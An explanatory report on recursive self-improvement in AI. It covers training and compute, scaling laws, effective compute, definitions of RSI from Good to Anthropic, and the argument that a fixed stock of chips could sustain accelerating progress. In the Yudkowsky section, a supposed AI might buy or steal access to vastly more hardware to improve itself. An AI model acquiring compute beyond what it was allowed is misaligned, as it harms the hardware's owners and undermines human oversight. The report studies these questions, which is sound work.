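# Recursive self-improvement in AI: does it require ever larger models and more compute?

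## How AI systems are improved, and what compute is used for

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then contribute more to making their successors. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in the 1960s, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed it further. For decades it concerned machines that nobody could build, but developers now routinely use AI tools to write training code, design hardware and generate synthetic training data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

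How far recursive self-improvement (RSI) could go depends partly on computing power, or compute. Compute comes from specialised chips, which require factories, electricity and years of construction, while a programmer can change software in an afternoon. Much of the dispute about RSI is therefore over how far AI systems could improve their successors by changing software alone. Understanding that dispute requires knowing how companies make a model and which steps use compute.

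### From predicting text to acting as an agent

A large language model, the kind of AI system this report discusses, is a very large set of adjustable numbers (its parameters, or weights) and fixed rules for combining them. Given a piece of text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a vast amount of text and code, and a program repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly so that the tokens that actually followed get a higher probability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. In Pachocki's view, most other techniques in modern AI use the intelligence that pretraining produces.

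The usual measure of success at this stage is pretraining loss, where lower is better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of one half gives 0.69, one tenth gives 2.30, and 1 gives 0. The pretraining loss is the average of these values over a whole text, normally one that the developer has kept out of the training data.

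A model fresh from pretraining continues text well but makes a poor assistant. The next stage is usually a short round of training on worked examples, followed by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model practises on RL environments, which are tasks with an automatic score, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests or solving a mathematics problem with a known answer. The model makes many attempts at each task, the scoring software grades them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic (the company behind the Claude models), writes that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless. RL also produced the "reasoning" models, which write out long working before they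 answer. Longer working uses more compute per answer but often makes the answer better, and several developers now use this to improve answers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Even after training, a model only turns text into text. To act as an agent, it needs a scaffold, the surrounding software that consists of prompts, a memory, tools and a control loop. To fix a bug, for example, the scaffold passes the bug report and some files to the model, the model replies with a command, and the scaffold runs the command and returns the result. This repeats until the tests pass or the budget runs out. A programmer can rewrite the whole scaffold without changing the model's weights. Raschka calls the scaffold a harness, and says that pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply that knowledge.

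### What a scaling law describes

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates pretraining compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

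A scaling law is an empirical regularity that relates training compute to loss. If developers keep the recipe the same and spend more compute on it, the loss falls along a smooth and predictable curve, and each further step down costs more than the last. Take an invented but typical case:

loss = 1.5 + C^(−0.1)

Here C is training compute, counted in multiples of some small first run. The 1.5 stands for the part of text that no model could predict, however large. The first run has a loss of 2.50. Ten times the compute brings it to 2.29, a hundred times to 2.13, and a thousand times to 2.00. Halving the part of the loss that compute can remove, from 1.00 to 0.50, therefore takes about a thousand times the compute. Developers value the curve because it is regular enough that they can fit it to cheap runs and forecast the loss of an expensive one.

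The rule of thumb for training compute also shows that compute can increase without a larger model. Doubling the parameters doubles the compute, but so does training a model of the same size on twice as much text. RL can also continue for months without adding parameters. A model can therefore improve without growing, so even if RSI does not need ever larger models, it may still need ever more compute.

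### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Developers can get better results by using more training compute, but better algorithms can achieve the same result with less. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, gives two examples from the Chinese company DeepSeek: MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs to handle long texts, and GRPO, which simplifies RL by grading each attempt against other attempts at the same task. Better data can have a similar effect. In pretraining, this can mean working out how much code to include, an example Raschka gives, and in RL it means more numerous or better-designed environments. Scaffolds improve what a finished model can do without further training.

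Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when the same result takes half the compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a company uses 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model, and its researchers then find methods that triple efficiency. A second run on the same chips, for the same length of time, still performs 10²⁵ operations, but its effective compute is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP relative to the old methods. In the invented example above, tripling effective compute lowers the loss from the first run's 2.50 to about 2.40, whether the increase comes from new chips or new ideas. Because either can produce the same improvement, we can ask whether new ideas could fully replace new chips. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls roughly sixfold a year.

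Estimates of algorithmic progress capture more than better algorithms. Researchers cannot observe efficiency directly, so they measure how much capability rose, subtract what extra training compute would explain, and attribute the rest to software. That remainder also includes gains from better data and, to some extent, from longer reasoning when the model answers, which uses compute that the count of training operations leaves out.

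### How to tell that a model has improved

Pretraining loss is a precise measure, but it cannot register anything that happens in RL. Kaplan makes this point against using loss alone to set limits on AI development, and the summary in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces the figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on a combined index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, and scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of the other OpenAI models in the comparison, with a loss of about 0.876, and still managed only 137, well short of the 149 of the reasoning model o3. (Each company measures loss on its own code, so nobody can set OpenAI's losses directly against Anthropic's.)

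Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, measure capability more directly, but each of them works only over a narrow range. Weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by stitching 38 benchmarks together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They gave every model a capability C, every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

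score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty the expected score is 50%. With a slope of 1, a model two units above the difficulty would score 88%, and one four units above it 98%, at which point the benchmark has little left to tell. A computer then searches for the values that best fit all the scores at once. Since many models share some benchmarks, two models can be compared even if they never sat the same test.

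The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this method to continuously updated data and rescales the scores to more convenient numbers, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index came out, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, measured in human working time. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. The index has the same faults as its benchmarks, including that developers can tune a model to the tests. It may also give a low score to a model that excels in one area, because it combines all abilities into one number.

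Better models do not always need more training compute. OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT generation, but Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65 at its "high" setting, a gap of about a year's progress at the frontier. The comparison slightly overstates the contribution of better software, because the high setting lets GPT-5 reason at length, which uses extra compute every time the model runs.

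### Where the compute goes

The final training run, which produces the model a company releases, accounts for a small share of what AI companies spend on research compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that share at 9.6% for OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimated 22.6% and 12.3%, using documents the companies published when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. These estimates have wide margins of error. MiniMax's share falls to around 12% if the final training runs for its Hailuo video models are excluded, but that is a lower bound because the total still includes other research spending on Hailuo. The final run's share of computing operations is probably larger than its share of spending, because chips sit idle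 less often during a final run than during other research.

A good part of the rest goes to experiments that test whether an idea works. These need a lot of compute because a technique that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Epoch AI cites tests of whether algorithms scale well as a typical example. Before committing to a final run, companies also rehearse it in what Epoch AI calls "derisking" runs. The remaining research compute goes to generating synthetic data and to models that are never released to the public.

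Inference compute is used to run a model once it exists. Most people encounter it as customers, when a chatbot answers them, but companies also run models in their own research to write synthetic data, to produce the attempts graded in RL, and increasingly to do the work of researchers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers publish how they divide their compute, and gave a snapshot of how Anthropic divides its own. AI-driven research and development used about 12% of Anthropic's research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

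The same chips can largely serve all of these purposes, so a company with a fixed number of chips has to choose how to divide them. An AI system that does research makes this choice harder, because it needs chips both to run the model that designs an experiment and to run the experiment itself. More efficient algorithms help, since they can reduce the compute needed for experiments and for generating answers, as well as for final training runs.

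No leading AI company has yet had to work with a stock of chips that has stopped growing. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Algorithms improved while the supply of chips was growing rapidly, and the record does not show directly how many of those improvements would have happened without that growth. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a trend towards a system that could develop its own successor "given enough compute", but how much is enough remains in dispute. If AI systems come to do the research themselves, must the stock of chips keep growing for progress to continue, and must it keep growing for progress to speed up?

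## What counts as recursive self-improvement

Whether RSI needs a growing stock of chips depends on what the term means. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of frontier AI development, note that everyone uses it to mean some feedback from what models can do to how models improve. Some people, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, call any such feedback RSI. Others require feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or AI development that runs without people. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) gathers definitions from 28 publications since 1965 and shows that nobody else adopted most of the terms in them.

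### From Good's machine to seed AI

In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

Good's premises do not support so strong a conclusion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or the machine may run short of something other than intelligence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites Good's sentence as an example of treating automated design as if it guaranteed accelerating progress. The philosopher David Chalmers stated the missing premise, which he called the proportionality thesis: more intelligence always brings proportionately more ability to design intelligent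 systems. He noted that it could fail if none of the abilities people want to amplify correlates with skill at designing software.

Yudkowsky popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and may have coined it, according to Cunningham and colleagues. His "seed AI" was a program designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Good's machine designs another machine, whereas a seed AI reads and rewrites its own workings. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) lists "recursive self-enhancement" and "the ability to add hardware computing power" as separate reasons why AI might pass the human level quickly, so he was already treating RSI as distinct from adding chips.

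Other writers kept the idea of a single program that works on itself. In 2007 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro described a system that understands its own behaviour and changes itself to improve, and argued that any rational system would want to do this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom treated an intelligence explosion as one possible outcome of RSI. He wrote in 2014, in a passage that Cunningham reproduces, that RSI "might continue long enough to result in an intelligence explosion".

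Yudkowsky's essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* (1 December 2008) argues, according to a later summary, that a process capable of developing other processes should either stall or take off once somebody applies it to itself. Progress at anything like a human pace would be very unlikely, on this view.

How much feedback this takes is the subject of a follow-up from late 2008, Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion*, which explains it with money. A friend who earns $100,000 a year buys one bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the payments. The friend's income rises once, to $100,500, and stays there. Had the friend held $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvested 80% of the payments, the holding would have grown by 4% a year, with each year's gain larger than the last. Yudkowsky likens a compiler that optimises itself to the single bond, because it speeds itself up once and makes no further improvements.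 (A compiler is the program that turns a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run, so it can also process its own code.)

Chips were the harder example, because engineers design each generation on computers that contain the previous one. A reader had claimed that this already made progress in chips recursive. Yudkowsky proposed testing the claim by asking how the pace would change if the engineers had different computers. The next doubling might take 19 months instead of 18 if Intel's engineers had to use machines from 1998, or 17 months if they received machines from 2018, so the loop would be very weak. If the engineers were themselves software running on the chips they design, chips six doublings better would let them work 64 times as fast, and the loop would be very strong. Yudkowsky admitted that the figures for Intel were guesses, and one commenter objected that nobody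 could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines together and hardly notice the cost.

In the same discussion, a commenter Yudkowsky addressed as Robin, evidently the economist Robin Hanson, observed that "recursive" could mean two things. It could mean that growth accelerates, in which case one has to find out whether a given process qualifies. It could also mean that factors form a ring in which each encourages the next, which leaves open whether growth accelerates. Yudkowsky accepted neither reading. He described adding a recursion as taking a process whose output depends on time, y = F(t), and making its speed depend on what it has already produced, dy/dt = F(y). If the returns are weak enough, the new process is slower than the old one. Current definitions still split roughly between Hanson's two meanings.

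Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, sorts programs that change themselves into three levels:

- **Self-modification** changes how the code looks without making it better. Some computer viruses do this to escape detection.
- **Self-improvement** tunes a program within its existing design, and the gains soon shrink. A compiler applied to its own code might become 20% faster on the first pass and 3% faster on the second, and after a few more passes gain nothing.
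- **Recursive self-improvement** requires that the system "gets better at getting better". It can replace its original algorithm with a completely different one, and do so repeatedly.

Buying hardware does not count as the top level. More memory makes almost any program perform better, but it doesn't make the program better at improving itself. To qualify, the system would have to engineer a faster kind of memory. Yampolskiy knew of no working example in 2015. He also says that true RSI would escape diminishing returns, which sets a very high standard and makes part of the definition something most people would want to test by experiment.

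### Five meanings, from weak to strong

The weakest definition in current use counts any contribution of AI to AI progress. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term "very inclusively" in this way, although it concentrates on the most explosive kinds of growth. The definition applies whether the AI does a small part of the work or all of it, whether it edits its own files or builds a new system, and whether the gains explode or quickly fizzle out. By this standard RSI had begun by 2022, when researchers used AI to find a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, a basic operation in neural networks. Under so broad a definition, "RSI has begun" is a very modest claim, since most technologies arguably feed back into their own development, as Cunningham and colleagues point out.

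A more demanding definition requires a speed-up that compounds. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described two versions of RSI in the newsletter *Import AI* in June 2026. The "prosaic" version, as Cunningham quotes it, begins with "a compounding speedup of the productivity of the AI labs themselves". A better model makes the staff faster, they finish the next model sooner, and that model makes them faster again. A tool that doubled everyone's output only once would not meet this definition. People can still choose the research directions and judge the results.

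Clark's "maximalist" version of RSI is an AI system "smart enough to autonomously design its own successor". Clark and Marina Favaro use nearly the same definition in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, where RSI means a system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". They add that RSI does not yet exist and is not inevitable. Scientific American's report on the essay weakened "fully autonomously" to "with little human input".

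Even the strict definition sets no pace, so an AI system that needed no help but took twenty years to build its successor would satisfy it. For that reason, some researchers add a standard of performance. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, distinguishes "adequacy", when machines can just barely keep a field going without people, from "supremacy", when the field would produce more if the people left. Cunningham and colleagues define "R&D automatability" as AI's ability to make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers for the same money. People may still hold the jobs when this definition is met, because companies can be slow to change or regulation may protect the posts.

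Other definitions are based on growth. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for the case where AI systems are enough to accelerate progress even if outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, don't grow. Whether that happens depends on how much each gain in algorithmic efficiency helps produce the next. A fixed number of researchers with ever better AI assistants could meet this definition, so it doesn't require AI to replace them.

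The most extreme definition, from the same paper, is mathematical. It defines an "intelligence explosion" as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. For example, if capability doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months. Forethought describes such a curve as a model that can fit for a while but must break down before the date when capability would become infinite.

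Growth can also accelerate forever without reaching infinity at any date. A quantity that goes from 10 to 100 to 10,000 to 100 million in successive years, and continues in that pattern, grows faster than any exponential but has a finite value in every year. Forethought shows that common models of RSI exclude this possibility, because their equations allow only growth that is exponential, slower than exponential, or infinite by a finite date.

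The term "intelligence explosion" also has weaker uses that don't imply a mathematical singularity. In a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers, it meant a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion*. Among respondents, 53% thought this at least 50% likely.

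Because "RSI" has this range of meanings, Cunningham and colleagues drop it as a technical term and use four others: feedback loops, R&D automatability, self-sustaining acceleration and intelligence explosion. This helps separate who does the research from how fast it goes. The five meanings run only roughly from weak to strong, since full automation and acceleration can each occur without the other.

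### What the "self" is

The meaning of "self" is just as unsettled. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks precisely what the "self" is, and there are at least four candidates.

One candidate for the "self" in recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the model's set of weights. A model that trains on its own best answers changes its own weights, so in a fair sense it has improved itself. However, developers also train successors from scratch, with new weights and sometimes a new design. Yampolskiy raised this problem before large language models existed. He argued that if nearly all the code changes from one generation to the next, the self cannot be the code. He suggested that RSI could stand for "Recursive Source-code Improvement", in which a system tries to create a different system that is better at the same goals.

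*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines RSI more broadly, to cover the model together with its scaffold. Under this definition, an AI system takes part in modifying itself, keeps the modifications, and uses the revised system both for its work and for further improvement. An agent that rewrites its own prompts and tools can therefore qualify even if its weights never change.

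The "self" that improves could also be a whole company. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models an "AI–R&D system", made up of the research models and everything needed to generate, evaluate, train and deploy their successors. A gain in capability speeds up research only after a delay, and some of the gain may be lost along the way. On this view, the human staff are part of the system that improves itself. Yampolskiy called such mixed teams of humans and AI "indirect" RSI, though he doubted that "self-improvement" was the right word while the scientists themselves remained unchanged.

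The widest boundary around the "self" that improves includes the AI industry, with its chip factories and paying customers. In some models by Cunningham and colleagues, AI raises economic output, which funds more compute. A new chip factory is then part of the self-improvement, whereas it would be an outside input for an agent that edits its own scaffold.

Salvaggio's own worry is about judgement. Current training works best where software can check an answer, as with code and mathematics, and success there may not carry over to the rest of research. Salvaggio compares a closed loop without fresh variety to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. The essay cites an experiment that gave AI agents the research questions behind unpublished papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents could build the software for their experiments, but they did not recognise when an approach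 had failed and they should start again. Later models may well do better. But if people decide which problems matter and when to give up, they are part of the loop, and a definition that mentions only the model is incomplete.

A survey of 1,250 papers offers a way to sort the candidates. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, place each method on two axes. One axis records what the system improves:

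- **its behaviour in use**, such as its answers, its scaffold or its memory (393 papers);
- **its weights**, through a training phase on material it generated (340 papers);
- **its evaluator**, meaning whatever decides that one result is better than another (318 papers);
- **the research process itself** (139 papers).

The remaining 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety. The other axis is who validates an improvement. A person may review every change, software may score the changes while people audit the outcomes, or the system may approve and apply its own changes with no human review. Nearly all of the work falls in the second group.

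Chen and colleagues mainly distinguish "bounded self-refinement" from "open-ended" RSI. In bounded self-refinement, the system improves against a fixed external evaluator, such as a set of tests. In open-ended RSI, the system also changes the criteria it uses to judge improvement. A fully automated laboratory that raised its score on one fixed benchmark would therefore still be bounded, however quickly it improved. Few published systems are open-ended in this sense, but the term RSI is widely used. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) examined 114 studies that ran an improvement loop and evaluated the result, and 90 of them call their own loop or system RSI.

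The survey's counts are only a rough guide to the field because they partly reflect the search method, one person checked the classification, and the most advanced work happens inside companies that choose what to publish.

### Five test cases

The differences are easier to see when each definition has to give a verdict on the same cases:

1. A compiler compiles itself and becomes faster.
2. Engineers design a chip on computers that use the previous chip.
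3. AI writes 80% of the code at an AI company, roughly what Anthropic reported for itself in May 2026.
4. A laboratory develops AI with no human staff, and algorithmic efficiency doubles every year, neither faster nor slower than before.
5. A laboratory's human staff work as they always have, and progress speeds up only because the laboratory buys more chips.

The first two involve no AI, so the table treats them as the technology in question. "Not shown" means the facts of the case are not enough to decide either way.

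| Definition | Compiler | Chip | AI writes 80% of code | Automated, steady | Buys more chips | Role of compute in the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any feedback | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if AI income pays for them | Not mentioned |
| Compounding speed-up | No | Barely | Not shown | No | Possibly | Not mentioned |
| Full automation | No | No | No | Yes | No | "Given enough compute" |
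| Self-sustaining acceleration | No | No | Not shown | No | No | Must not need to grow |
| Infinity in finite time | No | No | Not shown | No | No | Not mentioned |

The compiler meets only the weakest definition. It produces a faster version of itself unaided, but this is not full automation, because people wrote the rules it applies and it cannot invent new ones.

Yudkowsky guessed that a better computer does very little to speed up the design of the next chip. The industry's history is also evidence against acceleration, because steady progress in semiconductors has required an ever-growing research effort, according to work that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

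The 80% share of code doesn't show whether the speed-up from AI will compound. Suppose that researchers spend half their time writing code and AI cuts that time to zero. Their output doubles, but an even better coding model adds nothing, because the other half of the work takes as long as before. The gain happens once, like the return on Yudkowsky's single bond. In computing, this limit is called Amdahl's law. Anthropic reports running into it when AI produced more code and human review became a bottleneck. The speed-up can compound if each new model also takes over part of the remaining work.

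The definitions disagree most about the automated laboratory with steady progress. Favaro and Clark would count it as full RSI. Anyone who defines RSI by growth would not count it at all, and an outsider who saw only the models it released might notice no change. A forecaster wants to know whether progress will accelerate, and automation alone does not answer that. But someone concerned with human control has reason to care about this laboratory even at today's pace, since a flaw in one model could pass to its successors without human involvement. Yudkowsky's more recent case for danger requires neither automation nor acceleration. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off*, from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Nate Soares, argues that AI need only keep improving, quickly or slowly, until it surpasses people.

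Clark's prosaic version, as worded, covers the laboratory that buys chips. The laboratory's productivity rises, and the rise can compound if it buys more chips every year, yet AI contributes nothing to the research. Clark surely did not mean to include this case, but the quoted phrase describes only the result, not what causes it. Yampolskiy excludes the case outright. If the laboratory pays for the chips by selling access to its models, AI is financing better AI, which meets the weakest definition.

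### Where compute enters the definitions

Most of the older definitions do not mention computing power. In the passages that Cunningham quotes, Good, Omohundro and Bostrom write about intelligence and design, and leave open whether the hardware is fixed or growing. In 2013, Yudkowsky explicitly put hardware and algorithms into the same loop. His phrase "returns on cognitive reinvestment" covered investment in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, as long as it yielded mental work that produced better minds. This is broader than the 2001 list, which treated added hardware separately.

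Favaro and Clark treat compute as a condition for RSI, with the phrase "given enough compute". Under full RSI, once people no longer set the pace, Anthropic expects it to depend entirely on how much compute is available, or else on how quickly AI systems find ways to use compute more efficiently. Full RSI could make chips more valuable than they are now.

Progress counts as self-sustaining acceleration only if it can speed up without more compute. The same condition applies to the "software-only singularity" that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett described in 2025, in which AI researchers improve their own algorithms "on a fixed stock of compute". Only broader models of self-improvement, in which AI earnings buy more chips, include hardware in the feedback loop.

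Whether RSI needs more compute therefore depends on the definition. The weakest definition does not require it, because a model that finds a shortcut in a training program has improved AI without new chips. Full automation might require it, since a laboratory without people could need more chips every year to keep up its pace and would still count as RSI. Self-sustaining acceleration does not require more compute by definition, but it is an open question whether anything real fits that definition. Evidence that chips limit an automated laboratory does not show that the laboratory is impossible. Even if AI writes most of a company's code, progress might not accelerate if chip deliveries stopped.

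## The argument that a fixed stock of compute is enough

If a leading AI company received no more chips but kept all the ones it had, could its AI systems go on improving their successors? People often ask this as whether RSI "requires compute", and that phrase can express at least four claims:

- RSI requires ever larger models.
- RSI requires more training compute for each new model.
- RSI requires more experimental compute every year, because new ideas need more tests or larger ones.
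- RSI requires a large stock of chips, which need not grow.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. Training compute can grow without larger models, and a company could keep its final training runs the same size for years yet need more trial runs to find each improvement.

Almost nobody denies that RSI requires a large stock of compute. Even Davidson and Houlden (2025), who argue in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that progress could accelerate with no new chips, start from an enormous stock. They imagine an AI system that can replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. At a company with 1,000 researchers, that makes 30,000 copies doing the thinking of 900,000 people. To estimate how far such a system could still improve, they suppose that its training took 10²⁸ FLOP.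 Most of the Claude models of 2026 used less than a hundredth of that.

A company with a fixed stock of compute can also shift more of it into training. If final training runs take about a tenth of its research compute, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI's spending in 2024, the company could raise training compute roughly tenfold by giving up all other research uses. It could do that only once, and it would have no compute left for the experiments it uses to decide what to train. The unresolved question is whether progress can keep accelerating after the company has used up such reserves.

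### Five premises

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the modern case for a software-only loop in a Forethought report in 2025, and Davidson and Houlden built on it with a simulation that holds compute constant. By software they mean every source of AI progress except additional compute, so the term covers data, scaffolds and longer reasoning as well as algorithms. The argument has five premises:

1. Better software makes AI systems more capable on the same chips, or lets more copies of them run.
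2. AI systems can do the research that finds better software.
3. That research can go on, and speed up, without more chips.
4. Improvements get harder to find, but slowly enough for the growing AI workforce to keep ahead.
5. Software is still far from any limit on how good it can become.

If all five hold, progress at a company with a fixed stock of chips could keep accelerating for as long as there was room to improve.

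Sceptics reject different premises of the argument. Hardly anyone denies that better software helps on existing chips, but some researchers suspect that the largest gains appear only in ever larger training runs, so a company with fixed chips would get less and less of the benefit. Salvaggio and others doubt that AI can do the research, because they doubt its judgement about which problems matter. A third group accepts that AI could do all the thinking but expects a shortage of chips for testing ideas to slow it down. The economists and philosophers who study diminishing returns think ideas get harder to find too quickly for the argument to hold. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, according to Davidson and Houlden, doubt that the process would go beyond a tenfold gain in efficiency.

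The outcome depends on which premise fails. If AI cannot do the research, recursive self-improvement never starts, and progress stays at roughly the pace people can set. If AI can do the research but improvements get harder too quickly, progress speeds up when the company first automates the work, then slows again. An outside observer might find it hard to tell the early months of this temporary speed-up from the start of an intelligence explosion.

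A similar argument for rapid progress relies partly on growth in hardware. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of people, so total research effort will grow far faster once the AI share becomes substantial. To get the AI growth rate, the paper multiplies a 4.5-fold annual increase in training compute by a threefold gain from better training algorithms and another threefold gain from improvements after pretraining. The last figure is an informal estimate by Anthropic. Without the increase in compute, growth would be about ninefold a year, and that figure comes from a period when researchers had more chips each year.

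### Yudkowsky and Hanson

The disagreement over software and hardware predates large language models. A volume by Hanson and Yudkowsky collects their debate, which began in late 2008 and continued in front of an audience in 2011. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to recast the debate as a question about returns on investment, starting with the example of a nuclear reactor.

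In a reactor, each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. The average number of new neutrons that each one leads to is called k. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In the first artificial self-sustaining reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons come late, when the fragments of split atoms decay. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to produce the same k, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of growth depends on both how much each round of reinvestment returns and how long it takes.

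Building new chip factories is a slow way for an AI to reinvest its gains, and changing its code is a fast one. Yudkowsky compares an investment that multiplies an AI's resources by 100 in a year with one that multiplies them by 1.001 in an hour. Repeated every hour for a year, the smaller gain compounds to more than 6,000-fold. An AI that could choose would therefore improve its code before building factories. Yudkowsky supposes that an AI could make large gains with the computing power it already had, or with what it could quickly rent or otherwise obtain.

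Yudkowsky's scenario does not quite assume a fixed stock of compute, because the AI might buy or steal access to vastly more hardware. A footnote adds that more hardware also raises the returns on better algorithms, but that changes to an AI's code will eventually hit a ceiling. The later software-only argument is stricter because it also excludes rented machines.

This summary of Hanson's position relies mostly on Yudkowsky's account. Hanson pictured an economy of "ems", which are scanned human brains running as software. Anyone with a computer could copy a skilled worker onto it, so buying hardware would add labour almost at once. The world economy might then double every month to every year, instead of roughly every fifteen years. This growth would come from building more computers and running more copies. As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson also expected that no single AI would contribute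 more than a tiny part of the world's progress in computer science.

Yudkowsky thought that a given amount of hardware could run more, faster, larger or better-designed minds, and that Hanson had picked the first option, which would usually help least. No number of chimpanzees could match a person's intellectual work, although a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Hanson, commenting on a draft, replied that leaving a factor out of a model does not mean thinking it negligible. That is fair, but Yudkowsky answered that the omissions all biased the forecast in the same direction.

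Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed more deeply about what counts as evidence. Hanson wanted concepts that had already proved useful on familiar cases, and distrusted abstractions invented for a future nobody had observed. Yudkowsky argued that trends measured when humans did the research could not stay the same once the researchers themselves were improving. His most direct evidence was human evolution. Natural selection exerted fairly constant pressure on our ancestors' brains, and the later improvements do not seem to have taken ten times as long as the earlier ones. If minds could apply that pressure to themselves, and apply more of it as they improved, progress should accelerate.

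This is weak evidence about software. Nobody can measure the intelligence of *Homo erectus* precisely enough to rule out moderately diminishing returns, and evolution worked on brains, whose design problems may have little in common with those of a neural network. Yudkowsky called one version of the comparison "incredibly oversimplified". Davidson and Houlden relied instead on recent evidence from machine learning. But Yudkowsky was right to look for a return on investment that somebody could estimate, and the modern argument keeps that approach.

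### Why Good's conclusion does not follow

Good's argument depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that a percentage gain in the designers' intelligence brings an equal percentage gain in that of their designs. Suppose, for illustration, that people have an intelligence of 100 and build a machine at 110. If the thesis holds, the 10% gain repeats at each step, so the next two machines are at 121 and 133, and the sequence has no limit. If a gain in the designers instead produces only half as large a percentage gain in their designs, the next two machines are at 115.5 and about 118.4, and no later machine reaches 122. There is no explosion in this second case, even though every machine designs one better than itself, as Good required.

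The thesis also doesn't account for how long each design takes. Even the sequence that rises without limit would look unremarkable if each design took twice as long as the one before.

The fading sequence is the usual pattern in research. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary, economists led by Nicholas Bloom studied fields from agriculture to semiconductors and found that steady progress took ever more research effort. The philosopher David Thorstad raises the same objection to predictions of an intelligence explosion. If each improvement takes more research than the last, machines that design their successors may achieve less with each generation.

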